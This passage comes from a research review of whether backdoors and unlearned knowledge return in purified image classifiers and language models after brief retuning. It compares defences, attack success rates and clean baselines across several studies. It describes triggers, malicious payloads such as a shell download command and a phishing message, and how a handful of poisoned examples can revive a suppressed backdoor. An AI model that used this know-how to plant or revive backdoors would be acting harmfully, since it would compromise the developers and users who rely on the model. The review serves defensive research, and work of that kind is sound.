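- On ResNet-50, the BadNet backdoor returned to only 17.94% after I-BAU, and the clean model reached 4.10%.
- On DenseNet-161, the LC backdoor returned to 12.23% after FT-SAM, and the clean model reached 4.44%.
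- On ResNet-18 with 1% poisoning, the Blended backdoor did not return at all after ANP. Its ASR was 0.82%, which is lower than the clean model's 2.77%.

The same defences failed clearly in other settings. After I-BAU, for example, the BadNet backdoor returned to 100% on ResNet-18. I-BAU may have removed more of the backdoor from the larger network, or five images may have been too few to revive what was left. Testing only one number of images can't distinguish between these explanations.

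The poisoning rate affected relearning of the Blended backdoor differently depending on the defense. With ANP, ASR after retuning was 76.96% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, 54.93% at 5% and 0.82% at 1%. A backdoor learned from fewer examples might be easier to prune away completely. With FT-SAM, however, ASR returned to 32.16% at a poisoning rate of 10% and to 78.93% at 5%, and with FST it returned to 99.90% even at 1%.

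This unevenness is common in research on backdoor defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments, and found that measured effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. A retuning result for one architecture and one trigger is therefore weak evidence about how the same defence performs with a different architecture or trigger.

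On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Min and colleagues report results for only three of the defences (FT-SAM, FST and BTI) and three of the attacks. They left out LC because it did not reliably plant a backdoor there. ASR after retuning ranged from 38.13% to 100% for the purified models and never exceeded 2.72% for the clean model. The clean model's ASR stayed low even though the retuning sets held up to 35 poisoned images, more than three times the largest number used on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that the learning rate was ten times lower.

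### Exact purification

Of the defended models in the table, only the one that underwent exact purification kept a low ASR. Averaged over the four attacks, its ASR rose from 1.34% to 2.22%, while the clean model's ended at 2.73%. The highest ASR for an exactly purified model in any experiment was 6.28%, for SSBA on ResNet-50, where the clean model reached 3.03%. In the main setting, exact purification lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point.

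A network that once had a backdoor can therefore resist retuning about as well as one that never did. BTI also trains on triggered images with correct labels, but it uses reconstructed triggers, and after it the backdoors returned to between 68.57% and 100%. Min and colleagues conclude that reconstruction misses some of the features the backdoor depends on. They also found that exact purification moves the weights further from the backdoored ones than the other defences do, and they designed a defence, Path-Aware Minimization, to imitate this.

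Exact purification might still leave part of the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for other inputs that could set off the same backdoor in image classifiers. They averaged the network's internal features over clean images and over triggered ones, and took the difference as the backdoor's direction. They then searched for small pixel changes that moved an image along this direction and towards the attacker's label. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, the new changes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The three defences they tested included unlearning by fine-tuning.

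A high success rate does not prove that the backdoor survives, because the new patterns could be ordinary adversarial examples. Stronger evidence is that an ordinary search for such patterns, without being directed toward the backdoor, could end up in the same region of the network's features. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, had already revived backdoors in defended image models by altering the trigger, without any training. The query-based attack of Min and colleagues also leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged.

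These findings limit what we can conclude from exact purification's low ASR. Min and colleagues retuned with the same triggers that exact purification had trained the model to ignore. The model may have learned to resist only those triggers, while the internal connection from the backdoor's features to the target label survives. One test would be to retune an exactly purified model with a different trigger for the same label and compare it with a clean model.

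### What may not carry over to language models

Min and colleagues left language models to future work, and their results may not carry over. Their CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels, and the BadNet patch always sits in the same corner, whereas a text trigger usually has to work in prompts of many lengths and on many subjects.

The payload differs too. In these experiments it is always one label, which the classifier already gives to every ordinary image of that class. To relearn the backdoor, the classifier only has to connect the trigger to that label, whereas a language model may have to relearn a whole command.

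Another difference is that the CIFAR-10 models, unlike the others, were trained from scratch. They learned the backdoor over 100 epochs, so the poisoned images influenced every layer from the beginning. Attackers of language models often poison the fine-tuning of an already trained model instead, sometimes only through a LoRA adapter. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet experiments are closer to this, because Min and colleagues took a network pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on poisoned data for ten epochs. Backdoors returned quickly there as well, so training from scratch doesn't seem essential to the effect.

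The clean baseline may be the hardest part of this study to carry over to language models. The small doses barely affected the clean classifiers, but a clean language model can learn a backdoor from a handful of examples, as Fu and Gao's did.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tested two pruning defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images as input. After these defences, the model's backdoors regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned samples. The experiment had no clean model for comparison, so the purified model may not have learned the backdoor any faster than a clean one would. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a clean LLaVA might also have learned it from 50 samples, although their models and training settings were different.

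## Measurements in language models

Fu and Gao's retuning test is more detailed than the LLaVA experiment and includes a clean baseline. They used LoRA adapters on small open models, mostly Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and fits on a laptop graphics card. Each adapter for this model had rank 8 and changed 168 weight matrices.

### Retuning a purified adapter

Before purification, the trigger or a variant of it produced the malicious command in 70.3% of 1,000 queries, made by combining 50 new instructions with 20 suffixes. After Fu and Gao projected a single direction out of each matrix's output, no query succeeded. They then applied the retuning attack described earlier, with five poisoned examples, to the purified model, the clean base model, and the benign adapter trained on 1,000 harmless instructions.

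| Starting model | ASR before | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Benign adapter | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 100% | 3.020 |

The purified and benign adapters were trained on about the same number of harmless instructions, but the benign one was the slowest of the three to learn the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain why the purified model relearned it so quickly.

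The first-epoch losses support the same conclusion. If they are averages over the tokens of the answer, the purified model's loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% for each correct token, compared with 10% for the clean base model and 5% for the benign adapter. The purified model probably gave the payload a somewhat lower probability before retuning, because the loss is averaged over an epoch in which the model was already learning.

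### The evidence behind each figure

The ASR figures in the table come from 12 prompts and one training run per model. The 95% confidence interval for 12 successes out of 12 starts at about 76%, far above the interval for 0 out of 12, so the small test set can't explain the gap after the first epoch. The benign adapter's 41.7% in the second epoch is much less certain, with an interval from about 19% to 68%.

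Fu and Gao repeated the test with 50 prompts and three random seeds and reproduced the gap in ASR. After one epoch, the purified model again had an ASR of 100% in every run, while the clean base model and the benign adapter had an ASR of 0%. After the second epoch, the benign adapter averaged 42.0%.

The gap in loss is less well supported. Fu and Gao emphasise that the purified model's loss was 5.7 times lower than the clean model's, but this figure comes from the single run on 12 prompts. In the repeated test, the clean model's loss was only 1.4 times the purified model's (2.266 against 1.649). They label the purified adapter in the repeated test as a different one, trained on three triggers with three payloads, which might explain the higher loss. However, they list the same weight norm, 3.4555, for both adapters. Two separately trained adapters would be very unlikely to share a norm, so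 one of the entries is probably wrong.

Fu and Gao also do not report a false triggering rate after retuning, so the retuned model may give the download command whether or not the trigger is present. This is all the more plausible because all 12 test instructions ask for help managing a server, such as backing up a database or listing open ports, and a shell command is a natural answer. The results show that the purified model relearned the payload sooner than the clean model learned it, but they are weaker evidence that the purified model produces the payload only when the trigger is present.

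Fu and Gao also used the 12 instructions to calculate the direction to remove. This overlap could make the defence look better before retuning than it would on new prompts. It doesn't help explain the fast relearning, since the backdoor came back even on the prompts the defence had used.

### How long the gap stays visible

At this dose, the gap between the purified model and the clean base model lasts one epoch. The smallest dose that would still reveal the gap is unknown, because the purified model had already reached 100% at the first measurement. Two examples or a lower learning rate might have been enough. Fu and Gao used the same dose throughout, so they measured only one point inside the informative range.

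The range also depends on which clean model the tester chooses. Fu and Gao trained benign adapters on different amounts of harmless data and gave each of them the same five poisoned examples:

| Harmless training examples | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after epoch 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR after epoch 2 | 100% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 45.9% | 33.3% |
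| Loss in epoch 1 | 2.265 | 2.408 | 2.799 | 3.023 | 3.081 | 3.164 |

With 50 harmless examples, the adapter behaved like the clean base model. With 500 or more, it was still below 50% after the second epoch, and further data added little resistance. All of them reached 100% in the third epoch. A tester could therefore see a gap between a purified adapter and a benign one for two epochs, but a gap between a purified adapter and the base model for only one. The base model is the stricter comparison because it learns faster.

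The result also depends on the payload. Fu and Gao built another backdoor that makes the same small model answer with a Chinese phishing message. After purification and one epoch of retuning, its ASR was 100%, but the clean base model had already reached 25%, a gap of 75 points. At this first measurement, the clean model was well above the 5% ceiling for a conservative dose. The clean model produced the phishing message more often than the shell command, although its loss on the phishing message was higher (3.10 versus 2.27).

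### Larger models and other triggers

Fu and Gao also retuned purified adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and both models fully regained the backdoor in one epoch. Their first-epoch losses were 0.017 and 0.076, far lower than the smallest model's. InternLM2.5-1.8B, from another developer, had a loss of 0.160.

These results are consistent with fast relearning in larger models, but the comparison with clean models is incomplete. Fu and Gao report the clean base model's loss for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen (2.46) and InternLM (2.62), but not its attack success rate. For the 3-billion-parameter model they report neither. The clean 1.5-billion-parameter model probably stayed near 0% after one epoch, because a more heavily purified adapter with a lower loss of 1.83 did. For InternLM, a heavily purified adapter with a loss of 1.63 reached 100% in the first epoch, so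 a clean model might have done so as well.

The study did not retune an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, its largest model. It also did not retune Spark-X2.6-4B, because the projection had failed to purify it. After the projection, that model's training trigger still worked every time, and the attack success rate on varied suffixes fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

Further experiments planted backdoors with other triggers in the smallest model, to test whether the result was particular to a code comment at the end of a prompt. The triggers were natural business phrases, a clause at the beginning or in the middle of the prompt, sentences built on double negation, and a pair of clauses that had to appear together. Each time, the adapter with one direction removed reached a 100% attack success rate after one epoch, with losses between 0.038 and 0.960.

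Some of these cases are weaker evidence of relearning than they appear. The projection left an ASR of 54.2% for the double-negation trigger and 8.3% for the inserted clause, so it had not removed the double-negation backdoor. To teach the model to require both of the paired clauses, Fu and Gao added, for each clause, 90 harmless examples containing only that clause. The resulting backdoor had an ASR of only 25%, but the ASR was 100% after purification and retuning on five poisoned examples, so the retuning did not simply recover the original backdoor. The retuned model may have learned a looser trigger that responds to one clause, since nothing in the five examples penalised that. Fu and Gao also give no clean baseline for any of these triggers.

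### Projections that delay the return

The one-direction projection changes only $B$, the matrix that writes the adapter's output. Fu and Gao tried to remove more by projecting $A$ as well, and by repeating the procedure on what was left. After several rounds the adapter becomes

$$B' = (I-UU^\top)B,\qquad A' = A(I-VV^\top),$$

where the columns of $U$ are the output directions removed so far and the columns of $V$ the input directions. They make each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that no round removes the same thing twice. They then merged and retuned the adapter after every round.

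| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after epoch 1 | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| ASR after epoch 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss in epoch 1 | 0.424 | 0.883 | 1.236 | 1.558 | 1.770 | 1.978 |
| Reduction in the norm of $B$ | 19% | 31% | 40% | 49% | 58% | 67% |

The percentages are again shares of 12 prompts, so the first-epoch row amounts to 12, 12, 9, 5, 1 and 0 successes. The decline is steady even with so few prompts. The loss rises in every round, so it distinguishes between the first two rounds, where ASR is at its ceiling. Here, a stronger defence appears able to shrink the relearning gap gradually. In a separate test with 50 prompts and three seeds, one round of projection on both matrices gave an ASR of 48.7% after the first epoch, compared with 100% in the corresponding row of the table. The two tests differ in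 their prompts and possibly in their adapters, so the exact number of rounds a defender needs is uncertain.

Fu and Gao then removed six directions from both matrices in one pass, a method they call dual-subspace erasure. This leaves at most two of the adapter's eight dimensions. The attack success rate after the first epoch was 0%, both with 12 prompts and with 50 prompts and three seeds. After the second epoch it was 100%, the same as for the clean base model. On InternLM, the backdoor returned fully in the first epoch despite the same method.

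By this test, the heavily projected adapter relearns the backdoor about as slowly as a clean model learns it, but it has also lost most of its benign skill. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 24.1 on held-out benign answers, compared with 24.6 with the adapter switched off and 6.1 for an adapter trained only on 1,000 benign examples. The one-direction projection scored 23.3, so it also kept little of the benign skill by this measure, even though it left most of the backdoor's advantage in relearning. After one-direction projection, the model answered 38.3% of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the clean base model, so its general ability did not suffer.

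Something has to be added to make relearning slower than in the clean model. Fu and Gao filled the six vacated dimensions with the strongest components of a benign adapter, chosen not to overlap with what remained of the purified one. After this change, ASR after the second epoch was 25.0% on 12 prompts and 43.3% in the larger test, and perplexity improved to 6.5. All of these models still reached 100% ASR in the third epoch.

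This defence is not quite training-free, because somebody has to train the benign adapter first. The combined adapter behaves much like the benign one. In the larger test, the combined adapter had a second-epoch ASR of 43.3% and a weight-change norm of 9.89, compared with 42.0% and 10.09 for the benign adapter. The purified remnant's norm was only 1.28. A defender who already has a good benign adapter for the task could use it and discard the suspect one. When the benign adapter took less training (100 examples, about a minute), the combined adapter's ASR in the larger test was 5.3% after the first epoch and 81.3% after the second.

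### Retests of other defences

Fu and Gao ran the same retuning attack on their own versions of several published defences, all on the smallest Qwen model. Fine-Pruning and ANP normally remove neurons, but in these versions they remove some of the adapter's eight rank channels (each a column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$). Another baseline deletes the strongest component of $B$ without using any inputs. Fu and Gao also rebuilt three defences from 2026. Li and Kim's null-space projection removes directions from both sides of the adapter's weight change. NEEDLE, by Kim, Lampos and Drayson, removes the backdoor's direction but protects the direction that matters most on clean inputs. The third is a steering method from *LoRA-Patch*, by Huo, Jiang and colleagues.

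| Defence as Fu and Gao built it | ASR before retuning | ASR after epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, 1 channel | 49.2% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning, 4 channels | 0% | 100% |
| ANP, 1 channel | 28.7% | 100% |
| ANP, 2 channels | 0% | 100% |
| Strongest component of $B$ deleted | 0% | 100% |
| Li and Kim, directions taken from the weights | 0% | 97.2% |
| Li and Kim, directions taken from activations | 0% | 91.7% |
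| NEEDLE | 27.5% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch, as a weight edit | 0% | 100% |
| $B$ set to zero | 0% | 0% |

Every method that kept part of the adapter lost nearly all its protection in one epoch, while the clean model's ASR stayed at zero. Rounding the weights of the one-direction projection to fewer bits, as developers do to make models smaller, also helped little. ASR after the first epoch was 100% with 8-bit and 4-bit weights and 91.7% with 2-bit weights.

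The table's rows for NEEDLE and the one-channel versions of the pruning methods do not measure relearning, because these defences had not suppressed the backdoor before retuning began. Fu and Gao found how many channels to prune to bring ASR to zero by testing different numbers on triggered queries, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. They also reimplemented all these defences on a model with half a billion parameters, so a poor result might come from the adaptation rather than the defence.

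The LoRA-Patch row is the least representative of the original method. Huo and colleagues don't alter any weights. They estimate a refusal direction for each layer, which is the average difference between the model's internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, first in the trusted base model and then with the suspect adapter attached. While the model is running, they add to the internal state $h$ of each of the last eight layers a fixed vector:

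$$\hat h = h + \alpha_b\, b + \alpha_o\, \hat o.$$

Here $b$ is the base model's refusal direction, $\hat o$ is the part of the suspect model's direction that is perpendicular to it, and $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ set the strength of each. Fu and Gao instead edited $B$, projecting out the backdoor's direction and strengthening a clean one, and their version reached an ASR of 0%. Huo and colleagues tested the original version on five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It lowered average ASR only from 76.8% to 39.0% on Llama-3-8B, from 73.7% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.2% to 50.1% on Mistral-7B.

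A retuning test of the original method would need to keep the steering vectors on while the weights train. If the tester merged the adapter and left the vectors out, the test would start from the untouched backdoored model. The result would also be hard to interpret, because 39% of attacks succeed before retuning starts. The other defences in that comparison are even less suitable for such a test, because they leave most attacks working. On Llama-3-8B, average ASR was 78.4% after clean fine-tuning, 80.2% after pruning and 74.6% after CROW, although CROW had almost completely suppressed a different backdoor in its developers' tests.

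### Re-poisoning a vision-language model

The same requirement affects *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a vision model that turns an image into features, a language model that writes the answer, and a small network between them, the projector, that converts the features into a form the language model can use. Only the projector is trained in the main experiments. The attack makes the model write "you have been hacked lol" when it captions an image containing a trigger. The paper's defence, OrthoPurify, fine-tunes the original projector for eight steps on 64 clean samples. It then compares the directions of the resulting changes with those in the suspect projector, and projects out the directions that have no benign counterpart.

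Yang and colleagues, who developed OrthoPurify, tested whether backdoors return by fine-tuning the defended models further on 10 to 500 poisoned samples from two attacks. BadNet puts a patch of random noise on the image and replaces the whole caption with the payload. TrojVLM also uses a patch but inserts the payload into an otherwise normal caption, which makes the attack harder for some defences to detect. For each attack, they plotted curves for the undefended backdoored model and for models defended with Fine-Pruning, another pruning method called CLP, and OrthoPurify. The models defended by pruning regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 samples, while OrthoPurify's curve rose substantially more slowly. Yang and colleagues do not give percentages for the curves in the text.

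The starting points of the curves were very different:

| Defence | BadNet, ASR before re-poisoning | TrojVLM, ASR before re-poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% |
| CLP | 59.8% | 50.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the main captioning results, which use 512 test images for each setting. CLP had left more than half of the attacks working, so the backdoor's quick return is weak evidence about relearning. Fine-Pruning is the only defence in the plot that had almost completely suppressed the backdoor and then lost its effect by 50 samples. It included two epochs of training on 1,000 clean samples, but this did not prevent the backdoor from returning.

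Yang and colleagues could easily have added the missing clean baseline, because they had trained benign projectors for other experiments in the same paper. The original attack used 3,000 training samples, of which 300 were poisoned for these two backdoors. A dose of 50 samples is a sixth of those 300, though this comparison gives only a rough idea of how large the dose is. The largest dose, 500 samples, is more than the attacker needed to plant the backdoor, and a clean model would probably have learned the backdoor from it too.

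Some indirect evidence suggests that 50 samples is not many. For other attacks in the study, Yang and colleagues found that 300 poisoned samples did not produce a strong enough backdoor, so they used 450, 600 or 900. Clean projectors evidently don't learn every trigger from a few dozen examples. But those attacks mostly used fainter triggers than a visible patch, and the poisoned samples were mixed with thousands of clean ones. A projector would learn the same trigger faster from a retuning set made up only of poisoned samples.

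The dose is also incompletely specified, because the paper gives no learning rate or number of epochs for this test. If the number of epochs was constant, a set of 500 samples would give ten times as many weight updates as a set of 50, so the horizontal axis of the plot would combine the number of samples with the number of updates.

This experiment is a less direct test of language models than Fu and Gao's. If the re-poisoning changed only the projector, as the attack did, the language model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the projector relearned to turn a patch into input that makes the language model write the payload. The paper also covers backdoors planted and purified in the full 7-billion-parameter model, where OrthoPurify reduced ASR to 0% for both attacks, but it reports the re-poisoning test only for LLaVA-1.5-7B in its main form.

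### Which defence papers test relearning

Fu and Gao write that four directional defences from 2026 (Li and Kim's projection, NEEDLE, LoRA-Patch and OrthoPurify) had been evaluated only by their attack success rate (ASR) immediately after purification. This is wrong for OrthoPurify, whose paper has a re-poisoning test in its appendix. The main text of LoRA-Patch has no such test. Huo and colleagues report ASR, accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions, running time and the effect of an attacker who knows about the defence. That attacker trains the original adapter to keep its refusal directions close to the base model's, which raised the ASR after the patch from 21.2% to 60.6% for one backdoor. This shows how well the defence copes with a better-prepared backdoor, but not what happens when a defended model learns from new poisoned examples.

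He and colleagues continue training their repaired models on the data from which the models first learned to cheat. With their paper, there are six defence papers from 2026. Three test whether the behaviour returns under further training, and the other three appear to rely on attack success rate (ASR) without further training. For Li and Kim's paper and NEEDLE, this is based on Fu and Gao's descriptions, and Fu and Gao described a similar paper incorrectly. Of the two studies that retune on a handful or a few hundred poisoned examples, only Fu and Gao's includes a clean baseline.

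Nearly all the defences that Fu and Gao retested edit an adapter's weights directly, in one step and without training. Fu and Gao did not retest purification methods that train the model, such as CROW or the defence in which Lin and colleagues plant their own known triggers, or methods that merge in a clean model. The backdoor returned within one epoch after projection and pruning, but it may return at a different speed after these methods, which change the weights in other ways.

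## Relearning of unlearned knowledge and locked abilities in language models

Few researchers have retuned a purified language model alongside a clean one, as Fu and Gao did. Many more have tested whether a model recovers something that training made it forget or hide. Most of this work concerns unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to attack a computer network, while keeping the rest. A low test score after unlearning is as ambiguous as a low ASR after purification, and researchers investigate both with a short period of further training.

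These experiments differ in how much of the recovered behavior the new training data contain. If a few examples could not have taught a model what it does after retraining, its weights must already have encoded that ability. A poisoned example contains the full trigger and payload, so it can teach a new backdoor as well as restore an old one.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password. The training set joined two kinds of example:

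$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,y) : y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\ \cup\ \{(p+x+p,\ y) : y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $p$ is the password, an innocuous sentence placed before and after the problem. A weak model, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$, answers problems without the password, and a strong model, $\pi^{\text{strong}}$, answers problems with it. For programming, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and imitated a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing.

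They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. On tasks that need a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, recovery took a few hundred examples. They suggest that a whole solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

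One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. The password still brought it out, which confirms this. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a hidden ability can return when it is known to be present.

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already produced. Performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Any training that disturbs the weights seems to partly break the lock, though this effect was small compared with that of training on good answers.

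Another control compared two ways of locking small, 18-million-parameter models on a toy task of applying functions in sequence. Some models learned the task first and the lock later, through fine-tuning. Others learned both together from random weights and needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Purification also changes a model after training, so it resembles the fine-tuned lock, which was easier to undo.

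A password works like a trigger, but the experiment differs from a retuning attack on a purified model. No defender had tried to remove the password's effect, and the new training taught the models to use their locked abilities without the password. The result shows how easily a few examples can steer a model towards something it can already do, but it is only weak evidence of how much of a backdoor remains after purification.

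### Relearning after unlearning

Unlike a backdoor, unlearned knowledge usually has no trigger, and the model learned it from many documents during pretraining. But in both cases, somebody suppresses a behaviour and somebody else then tries to restore it.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on part of the forgotten text or on harmless public text. One experiment began with 15 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A model unlearned by gradient ascent (training that raises the error on the forgotten text) averaged 1.27 on the forgotten material before fine-tuning on public text and 6.2 afterward. In another experiment, the attacker split the forgotten text into two parts and trained the model on the first, and the model then produced keywords that appeared only in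 the second.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods and found that fine-tuning on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance, even though such data can't have retaught the missing facts. They could also raise accuracy on the unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold without any training, by rewording the questions or putting five worked examples in the prompt.

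Later studies found the same pattern in other models. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a 6-billion-parameter model's score on the forgotten material from 78.90 to zero, and a relearning attack brought it back to 78.21. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One version was unlearned with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs a model's internal activations on hazardous prompts while trying to preserve them on others. After a modest amount of training, this version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30.

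Some of the 11 models regained very little accuracy, either because unlearning had barely changed them and left little to regain, or because it had damaged their general abilities so badly that further training could not easily help. A relearning test of a purified model can be misleading for the same two reasons.

Hidden knowledge can sometimes be detected without retraining. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They examined public models that others had modified to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Infobae, a news site, reports that they compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had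 answered correctly. The measurement involved no training, so it can't have retaught the models the answers.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The usual relearning test counts the steps or examples a model needs to regain what it lost. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this count has no reliable baseline. If an unlearned model regains its knowledge of viruses in 200 steps, a tester can't tell whether that is fast without a copy of the model trained without text about viruses, which usually doesn't exist.

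They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method removes the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The unlearned weights would then be no different, apart from random variation in training, if the correct answer had been 1949.

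Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and split them into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on $T$ only.
4. Measure accuracy on $V$.

Retraining on $T$ can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the facts in $V$. If accuracy on $V$ recovers, the knowledge must have been in the weights before retraining.

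Most of their experiments used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the error on the forgotten facts while lowering it on other text. They kept the unlearning mild enough to cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other knowledge, and scored each method by its recovery rate:

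$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

The results were different for invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its accuracy on $V$ reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Part of the gap above 25% is probably luck, because 31.2% was their best result. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close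 to the level of a model that never learned them.

Attackers often plant backdoors by fine-tuning, so the birthdays resemble a backdoor more closely than the historical dates do. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretraining knowledge. Conversely, the 88% figure may exaggerate how much of a planted behaviour survives. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and RMU failed on that set too.

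They also checked that the attack finds knowledge known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

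The attack could still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on $T$ would restore the facts in $T$ but leave those in $V$ suppressed. High accuracy on $V$ is therefore good evidence that the knowledge was hidden, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was removed.

### Why a backdoor leaves nothing to hold out

A backdoor with one trigger and one payload can't be split into $T$ and $V$ because every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the payload. Held-out test prompts contain the same trigger and are meant to produce the same payload. Success on them shows that the behaviour applies to new instructions, but not whether the link between trigger and payload was already in the weights or was learned from the retuning data.

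Backdoor researchers have an advantage over Deeb and Roger because they have a copy of the model from before the poisoning. They have to use this clean baseline, rather than held-out facts, to distinguish relearning from new learning.

A tester could combine the two designs by planting several backdoors, each with its own trigger and an unrelated payload, then purifying the model and retuning it on some of them. If one of the others came back, the model could not have learned it from the retuning data. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, since the defence might have suppressed each backdoor separately.

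The closest experiment is probably one by Greenblatt and colleagues, who locked some models with a different password for each subject area. They then fine-tuned the models on 512 good answers from a single area, without passwords. Performance in the other areas usually rose as much as if the examples had come from every area, though this varied on MMLU. Unlocking one ability can evidently unlock others that had a different password. But these models only had to stop giving weak answers, whereas a model regaining a backdoor would have to respond to its trigger again.

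### A secret that returns within three steps

An experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, May 2026) comes closer to the form of a backdoor, with fixed opening words in place of the trigger and a short secret in place of the payload. Rupa and Andy trained a very small language model, with about 810,000 parameters, until it completed the opening words with the secret every time. They edited different parts of the model to stop this, then trained each edited version on the secret itself. They counted the secret as recovered when the model gave it a probability above 0.90.

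| Part of the model edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix (part of the attention mechanism) | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feedforward block | 3 |
| Embedding (the table that turns characters into numbers) | 2 |

The first row is strange because the unedited model already knew the secret and should have needed no steps. Perhaps the first training step briefly disturbed its memory, or the count includes a step before the first measurement. Rupa and Andy don't explain it. If a model that never lost the secret can score 2, the differences between 1, 2 and 3 are too small to rank the edits.

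The comparison shows that none of the edits made the secret much harder to restore than in a model that still had it. Rupa and Andy go further and conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. That is plausible, but the comparison includes no model that had never learned the secret. A network this small might learn a short string in a few steps anyway if the learning rate is high enough. The best baseline would be a model trained on the same text without the fixed secret. They had built something similar for another experiment, a network that saw the same opening words with a new random continuation each time.

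They did include an untrained control in a different test, fine-tuning the edited model for fifty steps on ordinary text that never contained the secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a randomly initialised one. So in these tests the secret returned only when the training data contained it. This differs from Doshi and Stickland's result, in which unrelated data restored nearly everything. The models differ greatly in size, and unrelated training may more easily undo a method that suppresses a whole subject than an edit aimed at one string.

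Like this secret, a purified backdoor might stay inactive through months of ordinary fine-tuning and return after a few poisoned examples. A test that uses only unrelated data would miss it.

Rupa and Andy's results also suggest that findings from one kind of experiment may not apply to the other. In a 70-million-parameter model, they trained a classifier to recognise memorised text from the model's internal activations. It worked on passages memorised in pretraining but performed at or near chance on a secret they had added by fine-tuning. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may also be stored differently from pretraining knowledge.

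### Models that never learned the material

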